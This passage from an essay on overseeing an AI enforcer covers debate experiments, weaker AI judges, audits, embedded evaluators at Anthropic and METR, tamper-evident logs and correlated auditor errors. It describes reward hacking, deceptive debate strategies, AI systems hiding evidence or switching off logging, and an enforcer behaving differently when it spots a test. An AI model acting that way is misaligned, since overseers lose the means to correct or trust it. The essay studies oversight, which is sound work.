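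Volunteers first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up. About half of the volunteers in each experiment began with the wrong general belief.

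In the debate condition, each volunteer read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which defended different statements in up to 100 words per turn. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the false one, and the volunteer could question it. The volunteers then chose again.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 92 | 80 |
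| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The last row is the most worrying for an enforcer that briefs its own judges. The volunteers in the consultant's audience could ask questions, as the settlement's judges can, but they still became much more confident and slightly less accurate.

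The headline figures are harder to compare than they appear because the debate group began with a lower score and had more room to improve. It finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The changes of mind are better evidence. Debate corrected nearly five people for each one it misled, whereas consultancy misled slightly more people than it corrected.

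A success rate of 57.6% is also poor for a court. Among volunteers who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after a debate, so most were still wrong. When Carro and colleagues asked another group a different question on the same topic as the debate, 58% answered correctly, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Some other findings could help a panel of three judges. The researchers grouped volunteers who had read the same debate into threes and counted the majority's answer, which was correct 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the volunteer's confidence raised the final figure to 65%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% after the debate and 62% after the groups talked. The settlement's judges might therefore do well to write down their votes before they confer. After a debate, 61% of all the pooled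 judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75.

The questions were short and factual, and no outside expert checked the statements. More importantly, the debaters were arguing about public facts they had probably learned in training, so each could contradict the other from memory. But an AI advocate for the settlement couldn't have learned in training that two families had left by boat.

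### Weaker AI judges and the habit of checking

If an enforcer took thousands of actions, human judges would be too slow to hear every case, so an AI judge might hear the debates instead. Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI models weaker than the debaters, with mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 47.5%. Two other models improved reliably when the researchers instructed them to start from a particular belief, but no pattern held across all the models.

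The stronger AI judges were still more accurate than the humans, because they already knew many of the answers. They would lose that advantage in the settlement's case, since no model could have learned about the flood in training.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the mixed results. They gave AI models 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from catching wrong answers. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

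In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful ones, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the disagreement instead. An opponent can therefore make a judge less careful if the judge assumes that somebody else is doing the checking. The researchers acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but human judges could plausibly become less careful in the same way.

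One independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This helps a court with many cases and little time. When the settlement's advocate says that the log contradicts page 12, the judges would gain more from reading the log than from asking the enforcer for another reply.

### What the settlement's advocate could and couldn't find

An opponent who has only the enforcer's record can expose bad inferences but can't supply missing facts. Even with just the 40-page summary, she could point out that one woman turning back is weak evidence that the settlement holds people captive, and ask who stopped the woman and how. But most of what the judges need to know is outside the summary, and how much of it she can find depends on where she is allowed to look.

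| What the judges need to know | Summary only | All stored records | Stored records and residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log says "turned back", and the summary changed this to "prevented from leaving" | No | Yes | Yes |
| The road outside the gate was flooded | No | Yes, if she finds the notice | Yes |
| The woman wanted to travel in the spring | No | No, because the enforcer deleted her message | Yes, if the woman says so |
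| Two families left by boat that morning | No | No | Yes |

Access to the stored records lets the advocate correct the enforcer's mistakes in selecting and summarizing evidence, but not its mistakes in sensing and storing, because the missing evidence isn't in the records. She might notice that no camera covers the jetty, especially if the enforcer has to list its cameras, and argue that the judges shouldn't assume nobody left that way. This would weaken the enforcer's case, but arguing that somebody might have left by boat is much less persuasive than showing that two families did.

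An advocate who finds nothing can also do harm, because the judges may take her failure as a sign that there was nothing to find. Suppose they start out 80% confident that the enforcer acted lawfully. They believe that she finds a serious flaw in 60% of unlawful cases and wrongly thinks she has found one in 5% of lawful cases. If she reports no flaw, their confidence should rise to

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.76 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 90%.

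But if the decisive facts never entered the record, the advocate would be no more likely to report a flaw in an unlawful case than in a lawful one. Her failure to find a flaw would then not be evidence that the case was lawful, and the judges should have stayed at 80%. An advocate who had no real chance of finding a flaw could leave them more confident in a wrong verdict than they would have been without her. To reduce this risk, she should tell them what she couldn't check as well as what she found. If she said, "I found no evidence of free departures, but I wasn't able to speak to anyone who lives there," the judges would have very little reason to become more confident.

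### When the false side is more persuasive

A skilled AI could make a falsehood sound more convincing than the truth, and a judge who can't investigate might not notice. Reedi and colleagues had AI models compete using prompts for different styles of argument. Over 20 generations, they kept and improved the prompts that won most often. In one run, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. In another run, however, the more successful strategies tended to make judges more accurate.

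Training can make the danger worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. When it trained alone, it learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit errors in how it is scored.

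When the researchers added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was also slightly higher (74.7% versus 72.6%). Training on the correct answers, which a court wouldn't have, reached 77.3%.

The critic also had to be restricted. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them, but acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated point. A limit of 150 words would be plenty for the flood notice, but might not be enough for a pattern spread across thousands of messages.

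There are two replies to the worry that debate will persuade judges of falsehoods. The first is that hearing only one side is worse. In Carro's experiment, the same model argued for the true and the false statements, and volunteers who heard both sides were much less likely to abandon a correct answer than those who heard one. The second is that judges can require each side to cite a record for every factual claim, and then check that record instead of relying on eloquence. This works well for a claim about a log entry, but less well for an argument with hundreds of steps, any of which might contain the error. Theorists are still developing forms of debate that could handle such arguments.

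### When one side has more resources

The enforcer would probably have far more computing power than a small settlement could afford, but in theory this needn't decide the debate. Elasky and colleagues describe work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) on forms of debate in which an honest side with modest computing power can hold its own against a dishonest side with vastly more. These mathematical results concern idealized debaters and don't show that an honest side can win without access to the facts.

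A more practical problem is the time needed to search the records. Kobayashi and Froeb model a trial as a comparison between the most favourable evidence each side can find, which makes it easy to see what happens if one side can search more records. Suppose each record, taken alone, suggests some chance that the settlement is holding captives, and these chances are evenly spread from 0% to 100%. If each side reads nine records, the most damning one the enforcer finds will average 90%, and the most innocent one the advocate finds will average 10%. Judges who average the two will arrive at 50%, which is what the records as a whole suggest.

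If the advocate has time to read only one record, it will average 50%. Judges who split the difference will now arrive at 70%, although neither side has lied and the records are the same. The judges could correct for this if they knew how much each side had read, so both sides should have to tell them.

Public funding would help, and an AI assistant could let the settlement's lawyer search two million records in an afternoon. If her assistant were a copy of the enforcer's own model, it would be equally skilled but might miss the same things. She would also still be searching the enforcer's records, so to find the families who left by boat, she would have to go and ask at the settlement or wherever they landed.

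## Fact-finding that does not pass through the enforcer

An advocate who goes looking for the families who left by boat may run out of money or find the settlement closed to her, and she can't make a reluctant witness answer. Judges could use their own fact-finders instead of relying on what she manages to find. The prosecutor in *Ergi* lacked practical independence although he was free to interview every villager, so a separate office with a staff would not be enough. The fact-finders would need ways to learn what the enforcer had not told them.

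### What the judges would need

Judges can find facts without going through the enforcer by both physical and legal means. A camera on the jetty could record events that the enforcer missed, and the judges could keep the film where the enforcer couldn't delete it. Investigators could walk down the road outside the gate and talk to the woman who turned back. A legal power to compel evidence would let the judges order anyone with relevant material, including the enforcer's developer, to hand it over. The judges would also need access to the enforcer's raw records and a way to protect witnesses.

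| What the judges have | Steps it covers | What they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Their own instruments | Sensing, storing | Two families left by boat |
| Investigators | Sensing, explaining | The road was flooded, and the woman changed her mind |
| Power to compel evidence | Storing, explaining | The text of the deleted message, from the sister's copy, and the developer's list of known errors |
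| Access to raw records | Selecting, summarizing | The enforcer had a flood notice, and its log said "turned back at gate" |
| Protected witnesses | Sensing, explaining | Whether anyone in the settlement stops people from leaving |

Raw records are the easiest of these to provide, because the enforcer already has them, but they cover only two of the five steps.

Witnesses might need protection from both sides. The settlement's leaders could punish a resident for saying she was a captive. A resident who thought the enforcer had made a mistake might hesitate to say so over a network the enforcer monitors. Investigators would have to meet these residents where neither side could listen, and the residents might need somewhere else to live afterwards. An engineer who knew about a fault in the enforcer would need protection from dismissal.

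Investigators could also test the enforcer instead of waiting for a dispute. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, the organization that reviewed Anthropic's hacking incidents, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The judges' investigators could ask a volunteer to walk up to the settlement's gate, turn back for no reason and go home. Since they would know what had happened, they could check whether the enforcer recorded it as a change of mind or an obstructed departure. The test would have to look like everyday life, because an enforcer that recognized a test might be more careful than usual.

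### Random audits and the list they start from

Investigators couldn't visit every settlement, but they could learn a lot from a random sample. If a fraction p of case files is false and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false file is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of files are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one, the same chance a judge had when she opened 300 records. The total number of files hardly matters, so 300 would do about as well for a million cases as for ten thousand. To have the same chance of catching a fault that affects only one file in 1,000, the auditor would have to check about 3,000.

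The formula assumes that she recognizes every false file she sees. If she recognized only half of them, her chance of finding at least one in 300 files would fall to 78%, and she would need about 600 files to get back to 95%. She would recognize especially few if she only compared each file with the enforcer's own logs, because a sensing mistake would appear in both. To catch that kind of mistake, somebody has to visit the place or find another source.

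Audits could also measure how often an unlawful action comes with a favourable record, which the judges badly need to know. In the earlier example the rate was 95%, and the judges learned almost nothing from the file. Suppose investigators examined 300 random cases and found that 60 of the actions were unlawful. If 57 of those 60 had favourable records, the judges would know that a favourable record was nearly worthless. If only 12 did, they could take the enforcer's records much more seriously.

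Sampling fails if the enforcer draws up the list the auditor samples from. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are false. If the enforcer leaves all 100 off the list, the auditor cannot find any of them, however many files she checks. If it leaves off 90, a sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including a false file. In both cases she will probably see 300 sound files and conclude that the enforcer is reliable.

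The omission could be an honest mistake, like the gap in the first scan for hacking incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. Either way, the list should come from someone who can count the cases without the enforcer's help. A network operator, for instance, would know when a settlement's links went down. Sampling settlements rather than case files would be better still. An investigator who visited a random settlement might find an action with no file, or captives the enforcer had never noticed. The enforcer should also have to submit its files before anyone draws the sample, so that it can't correct only the ones investigators will read.

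### METR at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to let outsiders investigate them, so we can compare what the same organization found with different amounts of access. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports during 2026. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important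 field. The independent evidence helped the company, and independent fact-finding would likewise help an enforcer that had acted lawfully but written a poor report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had a narrower basis for METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They assessed the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend). Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

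The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also read a longer version of the company's own account, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. The reviewers found these examples without any investigation, and the examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

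METR had much more to work with for its November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR staff access like an employee's. Six people received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

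METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

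*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a good example of what the access revealed. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was slightly under two. The company considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, and an auditor who checked it against that indicator would have passed it, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number.

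The public had to take most of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered, but it said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

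The October reviewers knew relatively little and could publish everything they wrote, while the November team knew a great deal and had to withhold much of it. The November arrangement would be better for a court, as long as the judges could see what the public couldn't. But METR still relied on Anthropic for records and interviews, and the company could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance. In the settlement's terms, it could correct mistakes in selecting and summarizing and question the people who explained the data, but the company had still done the sensing and storing.

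Reviewers can establish much less without access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers spent a total of about four months' work on it, only modestly less than the roughly six months' work by METR's November team. They found serious weaknesses in the reasoning. The argument assumed, for example, that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of faulty software, with no stealth involved. But the reviewers couldn't find out which teams used the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

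### Can a guest be independent?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company prefers this arrangement to publishing its evidence. Anthropic wants to be accountable to the public, but some of what it knows could help malicious people or competitors. It therefore shows evaluators the sensitive material and lets them report their conclusions and the evidence they can share. The evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

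*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. It was written in September, before either review came out, and argues that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges replied that a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

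METR's account of an earlier project supports part of this criticism. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed it their most capable internal models. No company could veto the final report, but METR let any company drop out silently before approving the release of its information. That option is much like letting an enforcer decide which cases go on the auditor's list, and it means readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

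The formal rules for evaluators are also incomplete. In September, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and by November the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, had published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the idea of embedding evaluators to the inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants, and objects that many of the forum's members share funders and former staff with the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's standard for independence leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who is offered four times his salary by the company he is evaluating and knows that he might not be invited back if his report is harsh.

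In the November findings, METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, which is some evidence that METR doesn't only tell the company what it wants to hear. But this is not a hard test of METR's independence, because a finding of rapid acceleration supported Amodei's case for slowing the industry down. He had already named AI's growing role in building AI as his main concern when he called for the slowdown. A finding that embarrassed Anthropic and served none of its purposes would be stronger evidence.

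The lack of secure authority seems the most serious of Gyges's objections. Evaluators can hire more staff, and METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Friendships can be disclosed or avoided. But an evaluator with no friends at the company would still have a reason to be tactful if the company could end the visit. The judges should appoint the people who investigate an AI enforcer for a fixed term that neither the enforcer nor its developer can shorten.

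Money raises the same problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The source of the money may matter less than the power to cut it off. American nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of their regulator's budget, but they can't choose their inspectors or refuse to admit them.

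Outside auditors may soon become more common. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But Stanciuc noted in September that no standards existed yet, so some auditors may have to start without them.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

METR's Ajeya Cotra argued for a more open approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), before the November assessment came out. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" what AI companies say about safety, because their claims are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. In Cotra's view, evaluators should instead look for new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult questions.

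Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they rarely share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. And readers could tell a tough evaluator from an overly friendly one. The last matters most for a court, because judges who received only a verdict from their investigators would depend on the investigators instead of the enforcer.

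The November assessment met this standard only in part. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

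The settlement's judges would need the power to subpoena evidence, which removes much of the conflict between keeping it secret and checking it. They could read everything in private and appoint a second expert to check whether the investigators' conclusions followed from it. Some of the evidence could become public later, since figures that would help a competitor now may be useless to it in two years.

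### Seals and cameras in nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have gone further in collecting their own evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each country keeps accounts of its material and declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements and samples. Between visits, they leave cameras in tamper-resistant housings and put seals on containers. In one common type of metal seal, each seal has a unique pattern of scratches inside. Technicians photograph the pattern before the seal is used, then compare it with the photograph when the seal returns to the agency, to check that nobody has swapped it.

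Sampling can reveal that a plausible written account is false. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Chemical analysis by the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the country had separated plutonium on at least three occasions.

The agency has also had trouble relying on countries' own lists of sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in places they had no right to enter. From 1997, the agency asked countries to accept an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared locations at short notice. An inspector at the settlement would need the same freedom, because the enforcer wouldn't list an exit it didn't know about.

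Even the agency's own cameras depend on the host's cooperation. Iran began withholding their recordings in 2021 and removed more than two dozen of the cameras the following year. The agency couldn't reconstruct what it had missed, but it knew there was a gap and could report it publicly. Judges could do the same if an enforcer switched off one of their cameras, but they wouldn't know about a gap that existed because the enforcer had never installed a camera of its own.

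In one way, the settlement's judges would have a harder job than the agency. The agency mostly monitors uranium and plutonium, which are hard to disguise from a good detector. The judges would need to find out whether people are free to leave, which can't be measured from a sample, so they would depend more on interviews and less on instruments.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

A digital record can also have something like a seal. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and no one knows of a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the judges hold the latest hash, the enforcer can't alter an old entry without causing a mismatch that they can detect by recomputing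 the hashes.

The judges don't need a copy of all the records to use such a log. If the enforcer pairs up the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, that hash represents the whole collection. To prove that an entry belongs to a collection of two million, the enforcer has to supply only about 21 other hashes, because 2^21 is slightly more than two million.

This would resolve some disputes at the settlement. The judges could confirm that the log read "turned back at gate" on the morning in question, and that nobody had edited it after the dispute began. If the enforcer deleted the woman's message to her sister after a month, its hash could remain in the log. The judges would then know that a message had existed, and if the sister produced her copy, they could check whether it matched the deleted message.

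But the log would not prove what happened at the jetty, because it would preserve a false entry as faithfully as a true one. If the enforcer had written "prevented from leaving" when the woman turned back, the judges could be certain only that it had written this at the time. The enforcer also has to hand over the hashes quickly, since it could write anything in the log before then. The judges and the settlement should compare the hashes they receive, in case the enforcer is keeping two different logs.

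More advanced methods have the same limit. With a zero-knowledge proof, the enforcer could show that it had run an agreed program on the logged records and got a certain result, without revealing the records. For example, it could prove that exactly 14 messages that week mentioned the gate, and nobody would have to read the residents' mail. This would protect privacy, but the count would cover only the messages the enforcer had logged, and the program would check only what somebody had thought to ask about.

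Whoever runs the logging system also has to deny the enforcer access to it. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools that record what an AI does as critical to security. An enforcer that could configure its own log could stop recording before it did anything wrong, and the hashes of the existing entries would still match.

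### What it would cost

Suppose each case takes two investigators three days. To audit 300 cases a year, the judges would need about eight full-time investigators, which even a modest court could probably afford. To investigate 10,000, they would need more than 270. They would therefore have to combine a random audit with full investigations of the most serious disputes, and most communities would never see an investigator.

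Investigation also takes time. METR decided in November, 16 weeks after the date in question, that models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. A settlement wrongly cut off could suffer a lot in that time, and the evidence could disappear sooner. Floodwater might leave the road within days, and an investigator who arrived the next month would see a dry road and an open gate. The judges could reduce the harm by restoring the links in the meantime, but they would still need someone who could reach the settlement quickly.

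Strict independence may deprive the judges of expertise. People who understand an AI enforcer well are likely to have worked for its developer or to have friends there. Under the rules Gyges has in mind for accountants, many of them could not take part. The remaining candidates might be unable to tell a serious fault from a harmless one. This is especially likely because, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A mixed team might be the best compromise. Former insiders could explain how the system works, and people without ties to the developer could choose the cases and write the findings.

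The hardest part of independent fact-finding to justify is that it adds a second surveillance system. The settlement's residents joined a pluralist framework so that they could live by their own code, and an AI enforcer already reads their messages and films their gate. The judges would add more cameras, interview people about why they stay, and keep copies of what they found. Some residents might reasonably prefer an occasional wrong decision to being watched by the judges as well. The copies could also leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

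The judges could keep their surveillance much narrower than the enforcer's. The framework's rule is about leaving, so they would need cameras at the exits but not in homes or meeting halls. The cameras could store encrypted footage for a few weeks and then erase it. The judges would hold the key and use it only if the enforcer had acted against the settlement. The residents could also keep a copy of the footage, so they would have their own evidence if the enforcer accused them of holding someone captive.

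## Rival AI systems as auditors

The judges' investigators could investigate only a few hundred cases a year. An AI auditor, meaning an AI system other than the enforcer that examines the enforcer's conduct or records, could investigate all of them. One person would need about 5,500 hours to read the settlement's two million records. 500 copies of an auditor, each taking one second per record, would finish in a little over an hour, while the road outside the gate was still flooded.

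AI companies already search their own records this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, over eleven months, about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Claude used it without the filters that stop it from helping to make biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 5 went through everything these people had written and flagged 1,197 conversations. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the conversations from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

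No human team could have narrowed 133 million exchanges to 62 so quickly. Staff could correct Sonnet 5's false alarms by reading the conversations it flagged, but to find what it had missed, they would have had to read some of the conversations it passed. The setting that switched off the filters had also kept the conversations out of the company's review logs, so the search was possible only because the raw transcripts happened to survive.

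### Three jobs for an auditor

The easiest job for a rival AI auditor is to check the enforcer's summary against the raw data. The auditor would look up the log entry behind each sentence. If "turned back at gate" in the log had become "prevented from leaving" in the summary, for example, it would show the judges both phrases, and they could confirm the change in seconds.

Searching for what the summary left out is harder, because the auditor has to recognize that a flood notice matters to a case about captivity. It would probably also find thousands of other records that might matter, so it would need a way to shorten the list. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes how Anthropic shortens such a list when it monitors its own AI agents. AI monitors flag suspicious actions, a second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and researchers read about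 50 of the remaining cases a week. But in two tests the second stage also discarded most of the real cases. The settlement's auditor might likewise find the flood notice and then discard it along with the irrelevant records.

After reading the records, an auditor could also question the enforcer. For example, it could ask which exits had no camera, or why page 12 doesn't mention the road. Mythos 5's answers to Anthropic's researchers changed with the timing and wording of the question, so the auditor should ask many copies of the enforcer each question in different ways. The judges should treat the answers mainly as leads to check, because they would still be the enforcer's own claims.

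### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose the enforcer misses 10% of violations of the framework's rules, and the auditor also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. But the two systems may find the same cases difficult. This is correlated error, and its strength is a number, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the systems always fail together. If each system misses a share m of violations, the share that both miss is

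m² + ρm(1 − m).

The m² term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With m at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the total overlap is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table shows the results for 1,000 violations, of which the enforcer misses 100.

| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by both | Missed by the enforcer but caught by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
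| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Adding more auditors might not help. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because every system misses a particular set of violations, while errors on the rest are independent. That set would then make up about 5.3% of all violations, and ten auditors would leave almost as many undetected as two.

Better systems would miss fewer violations, but correlation between their errors would then make a bigger relative difference. If each system missed 1% of violations, independent errors would leave one violation in 10,000 undetected, while a correlation of 0.5 would leave about 50 in 10,000.

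The same formula applies to false accusations, which are the settlement's main worry. In the earlier example based on Goldman's work, an inspector whose errors were independent of the enforcer's raised the odds of captivity from 9:1 to 81:1 by agreeing with it. An auditor with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.5 would raise them only to about 15.5:1. Judges who wrongly assumed that the auditor was independent would put the chance of a mistake at about 1% when it was about 6%.

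### How similar models' mistakes are

To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had to separate shared mistakes from shared success. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time, so frequent agreement proves little. Their score is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

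For yes-or-no decisions by two systems with equal error rates, this score equals the correlation, ρ. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the enforcer and auditor agree 91% of the time, while unrelated systems would agree 82% of the time. The score is therefore (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

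The researchers also tested whether AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Nine models judged whether other models' written answers to exam-style questions were correct, without seeing an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). The pattern was not limited to models from the same family. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

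A judge that shares a false belief will mark it as true, so the higher scores needn't involve anything like loyalty. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. They tested open models from 2024, but later work has found shared errors in other models and on other kinds of question.

For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, and described the models as, in effect, "a single oracle with noise". Over 568 questions, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

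It is less clear how much a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models sharing a developer or a base architecture made substantially more similar errors. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between models of the same family and unrelated ones. In its three larger data sets, the errors in two answers from one model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for answers from two different models. So a different model is probably a better auditor than a second copy of the enforcer, but choosing one from another developer doesn't guarantee much further improvement.

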